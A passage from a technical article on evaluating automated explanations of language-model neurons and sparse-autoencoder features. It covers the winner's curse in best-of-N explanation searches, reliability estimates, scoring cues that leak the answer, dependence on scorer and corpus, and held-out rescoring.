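| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

The 2006 paper gave 0.22 for a gap of one and 0.05 for a gap of two because of a mistake in the simulation. Anyone who uses that version's numbers will conclude that the bias disappears much faster than it does.

In the 100-example test, own error has a standard deviation of 3.2 points. If three explanations had true accuracies about 10 points apart, the best score would overstate its explanation's accuracy by only 0.2 points on average. If they were 3 points apart, the expected overstatement would be nearly 2 points, more than half of the difference the researcher is trying to measure.

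### Why choosing the highest score can still be right

In Hu and Tang's model, the candidate with the highest measured score also has the highest expected true score, because correcting for noise moves every score the same fraction of the way towards the average, which leaves the order unchanged.

Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, separate three quantities that are easy to confuse when someone picks the best treatment from a randomized experiment. Their definitions also work for the 16 explanations, whose best member has an expected true accuracy of 0.753:

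- The winner's score exceeds its own true accuracy by 4.2 points (0.778 against 0.736). This matters to someone who wants to know how good the published explanation is.
- The winner's score exceeds the true accuracy of the best candidate by 2.5 points (0.778 against 0.753). This matters to someone who wants to know how good an explanation the explainer can produce.
- The winner is truly worse than the best candidate by 1.7 points (0.736 against 0.753). This loss, called regret, matters to someone who only wants a good explanation.

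The first figure is always the sum of the other two. Lowering a published score reduces the first two, but it reduces regret only if it changes which candidate wins. In simulations, Berman and colleagues found that picking the highest uncorrected average worked well for minimizing regret. The uncorrected average also gave the best estimate of the winner's value when the treatments differed a lot, but corrected estimates were better when the treatments were similar. Corrections also tend to make estimates more variable. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026), which examines the same problem in rankings of language models, reports that correcting the scores reduces inflation but leaves nearly tied models hard to rank.

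The highest score can be the wrong choice if some scores are noisier than others. For example, suppose one explanation has an accuracy of 0.80 on 25 examples, and another from the same set has 0.78 on a different 400. The reliability ratio is about 0.10 for the first and 0.63 for the second. Given the average of 0.70, their expected true accuracies are about 0.71 and 0.75, so the explanation with the lower score is the better choice.

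### A test of the formula on rewritten prompts

Hu and Tang checked the formula using Qwen language models that rewrote their own instructions. The tasks were sorting questions by type, sorting bank customers' messages, and solving school mathematics problems. In each round, a model usually wrote four new versions of its instruction, and the researchers scored every version on 600 examples that the system never used for selection.

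They then split those 600 examples at random into a selection set of 8 to 256 examples and a remainder, and treated scores on the remainder as the true scores. For each round, they found the version that scored best on the selection set and measured its lead over the round's average on both parts. h² should predict the ratio of the true lead to the lead on the selection set. They repeated this for 200 random splits in each of nine settings, which differed in model, task and software.

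The predicted ratio was off by 0.064 on average when quality was assumed to be normally distributed, and by 0.034 when the actual distribution was used. The normal assumption tended to overstate reliability where a few rewrites were very bad, as in the example with two bad explanations. With 16 selection examples, the true lead was between 1% and 51% of the measured lead, depending on the setting. A prompt that measured 10 points above the average could have had a true lead of anywhere from about 5 points to almost none.

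This is good evidence that the formula works when its inputs are right, but the inputs came from the same 600-example scores as the results. When Hu and Tang estimated the ratio using only the scores a working system would have, the average error rose to 0.10, and estimates from single runs were even less precise.

A harder comparison used the spread of true quality from an earlier pilot and covered 72 rewrites that systems had accepted in their first round. The prediction accounted for the rule that a system accepts a rewrite only if it beats the existing prompt.

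| Selection examples | Predicted overstatement | Observed overstatement |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 9.0 points | 9.1 points |
| 64 | 3.8 points | 3.2 points |
| 256 | 1.3 points | 0.1 points |

The predicted and observed averages agree well for the smaller tests, but some individual predictions are far off. With 16 examples, one setting had a predicted value of 5.9 points and an observed value of 1.9, and another had a predicted value of 7.0 and an observed value of 12.9. Each of those settings had only four to six accepted rewrites, so chance could explain much of the disagreement. Hu and Tang describe the result as agreement on average, not as proof that each prediction is accurate. The formula also stops applying in later rounds, when the same examples have influenced earlier choices.

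These experiments scored prompts, so they do not test the formula on explanation scores. A prompt earned a point for each right answer under a fixed rule, whereas a language model that scores explanations can make errors that depend on the explanation's wording. Any such errors that vary between candidates add to e and make the winner's curse worse. The distribution of quality may also differ. After the first round, most of the rewrites were worse than the prompt they were meant to replace, and there is no reason to expect the same of 16 explanations sampled from one explainer. The derivation applies to explanations if its assumptions hold, but s and e have to be measured on explanation scores.

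## Measuring the noise in explanation scores

The formula for the winner's overstatement uses both the true differences between candidates and the noise in their scores, which a single round of scoring can't separate. Researchers can separate them by scoring repeatedly, but the estimates depend on what they repeat and what they hold fixed.

### Repeating the call, the examples and the choice

The easiest check is to send the scorer the same explanation and examples twice. Any change in the score comes from the scorer, since a language model can answer identical prompts differently. Chen (2026) ran this check in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* on Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities for a fixed list of answers instead of writing text. On two sets of examples, Jev reproduced fewer than 10% of its token-level predictions exactly, but the changes were tiny, with correlations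 of 0.997 and 0.995 between the two rounds.

A good result on this check is only weak evidence that the score is reliable, because the check holds the examples fixed and so doesn't measure how much the score would change with different ones. A scorer that always gave the same answers would look perfectly reliable even on a test of three sentences.

When the researcher rescores the explanation on fresh examples, the scores vary partly because the examples differ. The spread of these scores is the right measure of error for a claim about how good one explanation is, but it is too large for comparing explanations scored on the same examples.

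To measure the noise in choosing the best explanation, a researcher can score all of a unit's candidate explanations on the same examples, split the examples at random into two halves, and check whether the same candidate scores highest on both. Each half needs the same mix of activating and non-activating examples. Tokens from one passage have to stay in the same half, or the same candidate will score highest on both halves too often.

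The agreement rate has to be compared with chance. If the candidates are equally good and their errors are independent, the same one will score best on both halves 50% of the time with two candidates and one time in 16 with 16. The rate also counts a switch between two near-identical explanations the same as a switch between a good one and a bad one. The recipe at the end of this section compares all the candidates' scores across the halves, which uses more of the information.

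### How pipeline choices move a feature's score

The broadest measurements of noise in explanation scores come from van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*. They studied sparse-autoencoder features from two language models, Pythia-160M and the much larger Apertus-8B, aiming for about 250 active features in each experiment. They changed one part of the pipeline at a time:

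- **Corpus.** They explained and scored each feature on four collections of text: the Pile (a general mix), C4 (web pages), Wikipedia and GitHub code.
- **Draw.** They sampled ten passages from a feature's 100 most activating ones, wrote an explanation from them and scored it, five times over.
- **Explainer.** Gemini Flash and GPT-4o-mini each wrote an explanation from the same passages.
- **Paraphrase.** They scored the original explanation and three rewordings on the same passages.

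Gemini Flash was the scorer throughout, and the metrics were simulation, detection, fuzzing and purity. For purity, the scorer rates how clearly each passage expresses the explanation, and the score is high if the passages that express it also have the highest activations.

Their main statistic is the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), the share of score variance that comes from stable differences between features. It has the same form as the reliability ratio, but with features in place of candidate explanations. They follow the convention that an ICC below 0.50 is poor, 0.50 to 0.75 is moderate, and anything higher is good.

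| What varied | Model | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | Pythia | 0.028 | 0.151 | 0.076 | 0.122 |
| Corpus | Apertus | 0.155 | 0.414 | 0.018 | 0.110 |
| Draw | Pythia | −0.021 | 0.178 | 0.349 | −0.010 |
| Draw | Apertus | −0.049 | 0.071 | 0.162 | −0.078 |
| Explainer | Pythia | 0.568 | 0.747 | 0.295 | 0.480 |
| Explainer | Apertus | 0.435 | 0.846 | 0.129 | 0.289 |
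| Paraphrase | Pythia | 0.860 | 0.824 | 0.240 | 0.650 |
| Paraphrase | Apertus | 0.930 | 0.926 | 0.267 | 0.849 |

Rewording an explanation barely changed its simulation or detection scores, but every metric had poor reliability when the sample was redrawn or the corpus changed. The variation between corpora is partly legitimate, since a feature can respond to something that is common in code and rare in Wikipedia. The choice of sample is arbitrary, so it should not affect which features look interpretable.

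Fuzzing was poor in every row, and van der Ben and colleagues advise against relying on it alone. However, average fuzzing scores in these experiments were between 0.51 and 0.58, where 0.5 is chance, so there was little real difference between features to detect. Because fuzzing correlated most strongly with human ratings in Paulo and colleagues' study, the low values here may reflect this pipeline more than the metric.

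The team also checked whether the same features scored highest each time. They report "lift", which is the overlap between two top-ten lists divided by the overlap expected from random lists. With 239 features, random lists of ten share 0.4 features on average, so a lift of 2 means that two lists share about 0.8. Across draws, the lift for simulation was 0.82 on Pythia and 0.97 on Apertus. For detection it was 2.09 and 0.99, and for purity 1.68 and 2.22. The top-20 lists for these three metrics had lifts between 0.85 and 1.81. Fuzzing had higher top-ten lifts of 6.19 and 4.52, or roughly two shared features out of ten. On most metrics, almost none of the ten "most interpretable" features from one draw would appear in the next draw's top ten.

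Differences between sparse-autoencoder designs were small by comparison. Van der Ben and colleagues divided the variance among the four pipeline choices and the design, and the design accounted for 0% to 15%. The draw was the largest source of variance for simulation and purity on both models.

### Reading a negative intraclass correlation

A share of variance can't be negative, but an estimate of one can be. For five draws, the estimate is

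ICC = (B − W) / (B + 4W)

where W is the average variance of one feature's five scores and B is five times the variance of the features' averages. If features don't truly differ and all the variation is independent noise, B and W should be about equal. The estimate is negative when B happens to be smaller, and it can't go below −0.25.

On Pythia, the confidence intervals for both negative values include zero, so the values are ordinary estimates of a coefficient near zero. This explanation is simpler than that of Van der Ben and colleagues, who describe the values as rankings "less consistent than chance". Their description would mean that features that score high on one draw tend to score low on the next.

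On Apertus the intervals lie below zero, so chance is a less convincing explanation. The cause is probably a shift that affected all the features at once. The average simulation score ranged from −0.13 to 0.46 across the five draws on Apertus and from −0.12 to 0.52 on Pythia, and the draws ranked in the same order on both models. If each feature had been sampled independently, an average over more than 150 features would have moved by only about 0.02. Something common to each draw must have moved the scores, perhaps a random seed that picked the same ranks from every feature's pool, though the paper doesn't identify a cause.

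This version of the ICC counts a shift shared by all features as noise within each feature. The shift increases W but leaves B unchanged, which pushes the estimate below zero. A rough correction for the shifts, based on the published averages and standard deviations, gives simulation coefficients of about 0.12 on Pythia and 0.04 on Apertus, and purity coefficients of about 0.12 and 0.01. These are still very poor, but they indicate that the scores contain almost no stable information about which features are better explained, rather than that the rankings reverse.

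### Why these coefficients don't give the noise between rivals

Each draw in this experiment produced a new explanation as well as a new score, so a low coefficient could come from worse explanations or from noisier scoring. For one Pythia feature, three of the five draws gave the same description, "Algebraic equations, variable assignments, and mathematical expressions", but the simulation scores were 0.25, 0.73 and −0.01, which suggests that scoring noise alone can be large. Part of the reason may be that the test is small. The paper describes simulation as predicting every token, but the prompt it prints calls for one number per passage. A correlation from 10 or 20 passages has a standard error of 0.2 to 0.3 when the true value is near zero.

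The coefficient also compares features, whereas a best-of-25 search compares explanations of the same feature. The two comparisons can differ greatly in reliability. Suppose the 16 candidates in the earlier example, whose true accuracies have a standard deviation of 0.03, are scored on 100 examples, and that features differ much more, with a standard deviation of 0.20. Scoring one explanation per feature on fresh examples would give an excellent ICC of about 0.95. But the reliability ratio among the 16 candidates would still be 0.46, so more than half of the winner's lead would be luck.

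A shift that raises or lowers the scores of all a feature's candidate explanations together also makes the feature's score unstable, but it doesn't change which candidate scores highest. Van der Ben and colleagues recommend a stability check that requires an ICC of at least 0.5 and a lift of at least 2 across repeated draws. This check is useful for comparing features or autoencoders, but it doesn't show whether a scorer can choose among a feature's candidates.

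### A test with rival explanations

Chen compared rival explanations of the same features, using Jev to score all 105 explanations that Neuronpedia held for 49 features of GPT-2 small. Of these features, 43 had two explanations, five had three and one had four.

Jev scored every explanation on two sets of examples to see whether the choice of data changed which one scored best. The first set was Neuronpedia's stored snippets, usually 25 per feature and 17 tokens long. The way these snippets are constructed introduces cues that can raise a score. The second set was ten longer windows per feature, cut from ordinary web text at random positions to remove one of those cues.

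The same explanation won on both sets for 36 of the 49 features, or 73%, against 48% expected by chance. The winner differed for the other 13. Chen also split each set in half at random 2,000 times. Two halves of the same set had different winners 25% of the time in one set and 31% in the other, while a half of one set and a half of the other had different winners 29% of the time. The winner therefore changed about as often with different examples of the same kind of data as with a different kind of data, so the test can't establish whether the kind of data affects how explanations rank.

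The stored snippets did raise scores generally, with 90 of the 105 explanations scoring higher on them.

In the same experiment, Jev's scores ranked the 49 features very reliably but often couldn't be used to tell which of two explanations of one feature was better. Chen's split-half estimates of the ranking's reliability were 0.925 and 0.888 for the two sets, so high values like these can be misleading when the goal is to compare explanations of the same feature.

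The disagreement rate also limits how often a half can have picked the better explanation. If a half picks the better of two candidates with probability p, two halves disagree with probability 2p(1 − p). A disagreement rate of 31% gives p = 0.81 if every feature is equally hard. If a half always picks correctly on some features and picks at random on the rest, the average p is 0.69.

At ten windows per feature, a narrow win is weak evidence that one explanation is better. A researcher could report the leading candidates as tied or score them on more examples. If every feature were equally hard and the 31% disagreement rate came from halves of five windows each, about 18 windows would be enough to pick the better explanation 95% of the time. If the disagreements come from near-ties, more windows would help much less, but an explanation chosen by mistake would be nearly as good as the better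 one.

These figures come from one scorer and only 49 features, so each rate is uncertain by about six percentage points. They are also weak evidence about searches with 25 candidates, where the top few may have closer scores.

### Noise in human ratings

People make scoring errors too. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) measured these errors for image classifiers. They paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to mark which images contained the concept named in an explanation, then correlated those marks with the neuron's activations. In a trial with five neurons, 300 images and nine raters per image, about 13% of the ratings disagreed with the dataset's labels. The team chose neurons with clear concepts, such as "lizard", so the error rate may be higher for vaguer explanations.

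When a concept is rare, an error rate of 13% means that most positive labels are wrong. If 50 images out of 50,000 show a lizard, a single rater would correctly mark about 43 of them and wrongly mark about 6,500 others. A majority vote of three independent raters would still leave about 2,300 false positives.

Oikarinen and colleagues compared three ways of combining ratings: the average, a majority vote, and a Bayesian estimate of the probability that the concept is present. The Bayesian method starts with a prior probability, then multiplies the odds by 0.87/0.13 (about 6.7) for each "yes" and divides them by the same figure for each "no". With a prior of 1%, two "yes" ratings raise the probability to only 31%, whereas the average and the majority vote would both treat the concept as certainly present.

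The best version took its prior for each image from SigLIP, a model that estimates how well a text matches an image. This version needed about a fifth as many ratings as the other methods to reach the same accuracy. The team also used SigLIP to select images likely to be informative, then reweighted the results to correct for that selection. With two raters and 90 images per neuron, they expected an average error of about 12% in the correlation.

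The SigLIP prior makes the score partly a machine judgement, and it can change the result. In the main study, which compared five explanation methods, it raised the leading method's average correlation on one model from 0.151 to 0.238. That method had used SigLIP to write its explanations. It still came first with a fixed 1% prior, so the SigLIP prior alone doesn't explain its win. On the other model, the choice of prior changed which methods came second and third.

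Human ratings can also worsen the winner's curse in a search. Raters judge each candidate's concept separately, and this sampling method selects different images for each explanation, so the candidates' scores share less error than they would on a common test. A 12% error on a correlation of 0.20 is 0.024, enough to hide a small difference between two candidates. Averages over many neurons, like those in the main study, are much less affected.

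### Turning repeated scores into a reliability ratio

Calculating the reliability ratio from split halves requires no new scoring if the search log contains the predictions for each example.

1. Take a random sample of units, with all the candidates the search produced for each. For each unit, score every candidate on the same examples.
2. Split each unit's examples into two random halves. Calculate each candidate's score in each half.
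3. Within each half, subtract the average score of that unit's candidates. This removes differences between units and any luck the candidates share.
4. Multiply each candidate's two deviations together and add up the products over all candidates and units. Call the total P.
5. Square the deviations and add them up separately for each half. Call the average of the two totals Q.
6. Calculate r = P/Q, which is the reliability ratio for a test half as long. The ratio for the full set of examples is h² = 2r/(1 + r), because doubling the examples halves the error variance.

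Here is the arithmetic for one unit with four candidates and invented scores.

| Candidate | First half | Second half | Deviation, first half | Deviation, second half | Full set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.75 |
| B | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.74 |
| C | 0.70 | 0.68 | −0.02 | −0.02 | 0.69 |
| D | 0.66 | 0.66 | −0.06 | −0.04 | 0.66 |

P is 0.0028. The squared deviations add up to 0.0104 in the first half and 0.0056 in the second, so Q, the average of the two sums, is 0.0080. That gives r = 0.35 and h² = 0.52. Candidate A has the highest score on the full set, 0.75, which is 0.04 above the average of 0.71. About half of that 0.04 lead is real, so A's expected true accuracy is about 0.73.

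One unit is far too little data for a useful estimate, and a search with only two or three candidates per unit needs many units. Averaging P and Q over repeated random splits makes the result depend less on any one split. Resampling whole units gives a confidence interval for h². A negative P is best read as a failure to detect reliable differences between candidates, and h² should then be set to zero.

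Comparing split halves can't reveal a scorer's consistent preference for certain wording, because the preference raises the same candidates in both halves and so looks like a real difference between them. Scoring a few paraphrases of each candidate on the same examples gives a rough estimate of how large this effect is. If the scores of a candidate's paraphrases vary about as much as the scores of the original candidates, the scorer may be ranking the wording instead of the idea.

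## Checking that the score depends on the explanation

A split-half test misses flaws in the evaluation material, as well as a scorer's preference for certain wording, because they affect both halves in the same way. A larger test reduces random error, but if the examples give away the answer, it still measures the wrong thing.

A high score can fail to reflect the quality of the explanation for four such reasons:

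- The explainer has already seen some of the scoring examples.
- The construction of the examples reveals which answers are right.
- The winning explanation suits one scorer model or one scorer prompt.
- The winning explanation fits one corpus and fails on others.

### Examples the explainer has already seen

Most systems are designed to keep the passages shown to the explainer out of the test, but software errors can let them back in. Chen found such an error in delphi, EleutherAI's public software for writing and scoring explanations. The program draws the explainer's examples and the test examples with the same random seed, so the explainer had already seen 10 of the 50 test examples for every feature.

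Chen didn't measure how much this raises scores, but the limit is easy to calculate. If the scorer is right on 70% of the 40 unseen examples and on all ten of the others, its accuracy over the 50 is 76%, which is six points too high. A search could make this worse by favouring whichever candidate stays closest to the wording of the passages. Researchers can prevent the problem by comparing the two lists of passages and deleting any overlap before scoring.

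### Why marked tokens can give away the answer

Chen examined 1,001 fuzzing runs stored on Neuronpedia, covering 500 random features of GPT-2 small. In a fuzzing test, the scorer judges marked tokens. The language-model scorers averaged a balanced accuracy of 0.838. A rule that answers "yes" whenever the middle token is marked, without using the explanation, reached 0.979.

The rule succeeds because of the way the software prepares the passages:

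1. It cuts each activating passage to 17 tokens around the feature's highest activation. In 91.3% of these passages, the peak falls on the middle token.
2. It marks every token with at least 30% of the passage's highest activation. The peak always qualifies, so the middle token nearly always gets a mark.
3. Non-activating passages have no peak, so the software picks positions at random. But it resets its random number generator each time, so it keeps picking the same positions, which almost never include the middle.
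4. A mark on the middle token therefore almost always means that the passage activates the feature.

The stored runs don't record the marks. Chen rebuilt them from the software's code and had to infer which version Neuronpedia had used. A wrong guess would change where the marks fall in non-activating passages. If those positions are random, the rule averages 0.880, because an average of 3.6 marks among 17 tokens land on the middle token about a fifth of the time. That is still above 0.838, but the rule beats the scorers on only 523 of the 1,001 runs, about half.

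A second rule, which only counts the marks in a passage, gives stronger evidence because it doesn't depend on positions. Non-activating passages average 3.6 marks and activating ones average 1.9. The rule scores 0.969.

### The same problem in other test sets

Other test sets have different cues. Newer Neuronpedia runs on Google's Gemma-2-2B use longer passages in which the peak can be anywhere, so the middle-token rule falls to 0.552, but the answer can still be predicted from the number of marks. The current version of delphi always marks the 25th of 32 tokens in a non-activating passage, whereas only 4.3% of activating passages have a mark there. A rule that answers "yes" when that token is unmarked is therefore right for every non-activating passage and 95.7% of activating ones.

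| Test set | Explanation-free rule | Rule's balanced accuracy | Language-model scorers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia, GPT-2 small | Middle token has a mark | 0.979 | 0.838 |
| Neuronpedia, Gemma-2-2B | Number of marks | 0.981 | 0.794 |
| delphi, default settings | 25th token has no mark | 0.978 | Not measured |

The Gemma figures cover only 12 features.

Simulation scoring has no marks, but it is still vulnerable if the peak is always in the same place. Suppose a rule predicts activity on the middle token of every passage and nowhere else. If the feature really is silent everywhere else, the rule's correlation with the true activations is

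r = √((1 − π) / (1 − π + κ²))

where π is the share of tokens that are middle tokens and κ is the standard deviation of the middle tokens' activations divided by their mean. Take 25 passages of 17 tokens, 20 of them equally active in the middle and five silent. Then π is 1/17, κ is 0.5 and r is about 0.89. On the real snippets for the 500 features, where neighbouring tokens are often active too, the rule averaged 0.732. Chen also ran two language-model scorers on the snippets for 49 features. The commercial model Jev scored 0.478 and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 0.386, both well below the rule's 0.720 on the same features.

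A cue can distort a score only if the scorer can see it. OpenAI's released files list each neuron's five most activating excerpts first. On 400 of these neurons, a rule that predicts activity throughout the first five has a correlation of 0.227, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's published simulations. But GPT-4 didn't see the excerpts in that order, so it couldn't have used the rule.

A constant answer can also score well, as in EleutherAI's first detection test. The automated-interpretability test in *SAEBench* (2025), a benchmark for sparse autoencoders, scores the accuracy of predictions on ten random sequences and four chosen for their activations. If none of the random sequences activates the feature, always answering "no" gives an accuracy of 0.71.

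Random non-activating examples can also be too easy. Paulo and colleagues point out that most features are active on less than 0.1% of the data, so a random passage is unlikely to contain the word that matters. In the earlier example of a feature that responds to "stop" after "don't" or "won't", explanation A ("the word *stop*") lost accuracy on "the next bus stop" and "stop at the corner". If random sentences replaced those two, A would score 1.00 and tie with the correct explanation. Adding thousands more random sentences would rarely break the tie.

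*SAEExplainer* (2026) includes a harder test, in which people read an explanation and choose which of two texts with similar meanings activates the feature. Guessing would get 25 out of 50 right on average. People averaged 31.67 with explanations from a rival method, Activation Oracles, so those explanations helped only a little with close cases.

### Two checks on the same examples

The first check is to find the rule that scores best on the test set without using the explanation, and to report its score beside the scorer's. Useful rules to try are a constant answer, a mark at each position, the number of marks and the length of the passage. The researcher should list the rules before looking at the results, because the best of many rules also benefits from luck.

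The second check is to run the same scorer on the same examples with explanations shuffled between units. If the score barely changes, it doesn't depend on the explanation. For Jev on the detection test, balanced accuracy fell from 0.803 to 0.504 when Chen shuffled the explanations.

Both checks are necessary because a scorer can pass one and fail the other. The first shows how high a score the examples allow without an explanation, and the second shows whether the scorer used the explanation. On the OpenAI neurons, Jev scored 0.197 with the real explanations and 0.017 with shuffled ones, so it clearly used them. But a predictor given only each excerpt's average activation, and nothing about individual tokens, would have scored 0.288. Jev's score alone therefore can't show that the explanations help it find the right tokens.

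The web-text windows that Chen used to compare rival explanations also provide a cleaner test of the same 49 features. Each window is 64 tokens long; half are random, and half contain activity at a random position. The best position rule shared by all features scored 0.015. Jev scored 0.331 with the real explanations and 0.013 with shuffled ones, and the position of the peak can't explain this difference. About 0.285 of the 0.331 came from ranking tokens within a window, and 0.045 came from telling active windows from inactive ones. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 0.194 with real explanations and 0.019 with shuffled ones.

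Anyone who builds such windows has to reproduce the model's normal input format. When Chen recomputed activations on the stored snippets, their median correlation with Neuronpedia's values was 0.978 with the start-of-text marker and 0.082 without it.

For fuzzing, Chen proposes copying the mark positions of a randomly chosen activating passage onto each non-activating one. Chen proved that any rule using only the marks would then have an expected balanced accuracy of 0.5, but didn't build the test.

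Shuffling explanations is a better check than deleting them. Chen trained a small scorer on the stored snippets, and it reached a correlation of 0.526 on new features. With a blank explanation it kept only 12% of that score, but this drop exaggerates its reliance on the text, because it had never seen a blank in training. An identical model trained without any explanations reached 0.438, or 83% of the full score. A small scorer trained on stored examples may therefore get most of its skill from the format. On the web-text windows, the score of the model trained with explanations fell to 0.193.

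Some explanations score above chance on the wrong unit by luck. Paulo and colleagues report a median score of 0.51 for random explanations in both fuzzing and detection, compared with 0.76 and 0.74 for real ones. But a quarter of the random explanations scored above 0.57 in fuzzing. A check on a single unit should therefore average the scores of many shuffled explanations.

Shuffling can't detect every problem. If the explainer saw the test passages and repeated their details, its explanation will score well on its own unit and badly on others, just as a good explanation would. Shuffling also can't show that an explanation is precise, because an imprecise one such as "the word *stop*" would still beat an explanation of an unrelated unit by a wide margin.

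### Whether the cues changed published results

The cues make the level of a score hard to interpret, but there is no good evidence that they change which features score highest. Chen tested this on the 49 features, having decided before the analysis to report harm if Jev's ranking on the stored snippets correlated more strongly with the middle-token rule's ranking than with Jev's own ranking on the web-text windows. The rank correlations were 0.512 with the middle-token rule and 0.732 with Jev's web-text ranking, a difference of −0.22 (interval −0.52 to 0.06), so the result went against the claim of harm.

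This test is weak at detecting small effects. When Chen ran the same analysis on artificial rankings, it first detected harm when the cue had a weight of 0.6, so the test could miss a cue that changed the ranking less than that.

The language-model scorers in the stored runs don't seem to have relied on the middle token either. In the first 50 features, each of three scorers judged 16 passages where the middle-token rule gave the wrong answer. Each scorer accepted nine or ten of the 11 activating passages whose middle token had no mark, and rejected all five non-activating passages whose middle token had one. It is less clear whether the scorers used the number of marks. They did better on features where counting marks also worked better, with rank correlations of about 0.3, but both methods could work better on features that respond to a few distinctive words.

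Chen's separate comparison of rival explanations was too noisy to show whether the cues change which one wins.

### What a search could do with a cue

No study has tested how a search exploits these cues, so this part is inference. If a cue helps every candidate equally, it raises the winning score but doesn't change which candidate wins. The danger is greater if some explanations make the cue easier to use.

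The number of marked tokens could raise the score of an uninformative explanation. Under the fuzzing instructions printed by Paulo and colleagues, the scorer should accept a passage only if every marked token fits the explanation. Suppose activating passages have two marks and non-activating ones have four, close to the averages in the Neuronpedia runs. Suppose also that the explanation is so vague that the scorer thinks any token fits it 70% of the time, regardless of the feature. If the scorer judges each token independently, it accepts 49% of activating passages (0.7²) and 24% of non-activating ones (0.7⁴). Balanced accuracy is then about 0.62, though the explanation contains no information about the feature. An equally uninformative but narrow explanation, which the scorer thinks each token fits 10% of the time, would score about 0.50.

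A search on such data would tend to favour vague explanations over narrow ones when neither is right. The researcher should therefore build the shuffled control from the winning explanations, because they share whatever style the search favours. If the control used ordinary first drafts, a vague winner could outscore it just by being vague.

### Winners that suit one scorer

Chen gave several models the same job that GPT-4 had done on the 400 OpenAI neurons, with the same explanations and excerpts.

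| Scorer | Mean correlation |
|---|---|
| Jev | 0.197 |
| GPT-4, published simulations | 0.160 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.125 |
| Laya multilingual (322 million parameters) | 0.012 |
| Laya typed decisions (421 million parameters) | 0.000 |

A score near zero can therefore mean that the scorer can't do the task. The order of the top two also depends on the measure. Jev's lead disappears with rank correlation, where it averages 0.074 and GPT-4 averages 0.083.

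A weak scorer also hides differences between explanations. Paulo and colleagues had two sizes of Llama 3.1 write explanations of sparse-autoencoder features and two sizes score them, and reported the median fuzzing scores.

| Explanations written by | Scored by the 70B model | Scored by the 8B model |
|---|---|---|
| 70B model | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| 8B model | 0.70 | 0.67 |

The gap between the two explainers is 0.06 with the large scorer and 0.02 with the small one. If a small scorer also narrows the gaps between rival explanations of one feature, it will lower the reliability ratio, and more of the winner's lead will be due to chance.

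Two scorers can also be equally accurate overall but make different mistakes. *FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) had several models rate how well texts match an explanation, and compared their ratings with GPT-4o's. A compressed Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4o mini both agreed with GPT-4o about 88% of the time. But Llama agreed on 93% of the clear matches and 89% of the non-matches, while GPT-4o mini agreed on 79% of the clear matches and 93% of the non-matches. Llama rates texts as matches more readily, so swapping one scorer for the other could change whether a broad or a narrow explanation scores higher.

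The best evidence that explanations can overfit to a score comes from the same study. Puri and colleagues took neuron descriptions from Choi and colleagues, whose explainer had been trained on descriptions that did well in simulation. They picked the 10% of neurons with the best simulation scores and applied other measures. Purity got worse, and clarity, which tests whether texts written from the description activate the neuron, improved only slightly. Puri and colleagues attribute this to the explainer's training, but they didn't isolate that cause, and the measures could disagree for other reasons. Their own descriptions did better on purity, but they had used their own measures to improve the prompt, so these descriptions may also have overfit to the measures used to judge them.

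Results also depend on the scorer in studies that test whether an explanation of a model's answer helps a second model predict the first model's behaviour. These studies are only indirect evidence about units. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) compared predictions made with and without the explanation and found that lists of influential words made almost no difference or made predictions worse. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) used four scorer models and found that no type of explanation had a stable advantage across scorers and datasets.

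### Scorer prompts

Papers that use similar scores often format the questions differently. Paulo and colleagues show the scorer five passages at a time, while *Semantic Regexes* (2025) uses 15 at a time for two of its measures. The scorer's answer about one passage could depend on the others in the batch, so the scores may not be comparable even with the same model.

Chen measured the effect of several prompt changes on Jev. On passages made by joining stored snippets, a two-level rating scale gave an average correlation of 0.502 and a ten-level scale gave 0.476. On the OpenAI neurons, the ten-level scale scored 0.019 higher. Asking about each token by its number without repeating its text had a larger effect, lowering the two-level score to 0.341. The prompt that scores best on one set of units may therefore not score best on another.

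None of these experiments shows how often a new prompt would change the winning explanation for a unit. A researcher can find out by choosing a second scorer and a second prompt in advance, then rescoring the leading candidates with both. If the winner changes, the original result depends on the scoring setup.

### Winners that fit one corpus

An explanation can correctly predict a unit's activity on every passage in a corpus and still misdescribe what the unit responds to. Suppose a unit responds to any measurement, but the corpus consists of recipes. "Quantities of ingredients" would score perfectly, and adding more recipes wouldn't reveal the mistake.

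Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) gave the best-known warning about this problem in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. They found that the texts that most activate part of the language model BERT can appear to share a clear pattern that is illusory. They attribute this partly to the geometry of BERT's internal representations and partly to common corpora covering only a narrow range of possible English sentences, and they recommend using several datasets.

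Similar average scores across corpora can hide unstable scores for individual features. Paulo and colleagues found median detection scores of 0.74 on RedPajama-v2 and 0.76 on the Pile, both general corpora. Van der Ben and colleagues found average detection scores between 0.655 and 0.688 on four corpora for Pythia, even though individual features' scores were unstable. The instability persisted between the Pile and C4, which are both general collections, so differences in subject matter are unlikely to explain all of it.

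Van der Ben and colleagues wrote new explanations for each corpus, so their results don't show whether one explanation works on several corpora. To test that, a researcher has to keep the winning explanation fixed and score it on a second corpus. Finding a similar explanation in both corpora isn't enough, because in Van der Ben and colleagues' experiments the wording stayed similar even when the scores changed a lot.

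If the score drops on the second corpus, the next step is to look at the passages that activate the unit there. If those passages don't fit the explanation, the explanation is too narrow, though it may still describe the unit well in the first corpus. Sometimes there are too few passages to judge. In one large sparse autoencoder for Gemma 2 9B, Paulo and colleagues found that 15% of features were never active in 10 million tokens of RedPajama-v2, compared with 1% for the Pile. The researcher should report units with too few passages as untested, because dropping them would limit the result to units that are active in both corpora.

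## Scoring the winner on data kept out of the search

A researcher can remove the winner's curse from a published score by rescoring the winning explanation on examples not used in the search. This takes relatively little work because only one explanation has to be rescored.

### Three sets of documents

The standard procedure has five steps:

1. Assign each document in the corpus at random to one of three groups, before looking at any activations.
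2. Show the explainer examples from the first group and have it write the candidates.
3. Score every candidate on examples from the second group (the selection set) and pick the winner.
4. Record the winner, along with the scorer, scorer prompt, metric and number of examples for the final test.
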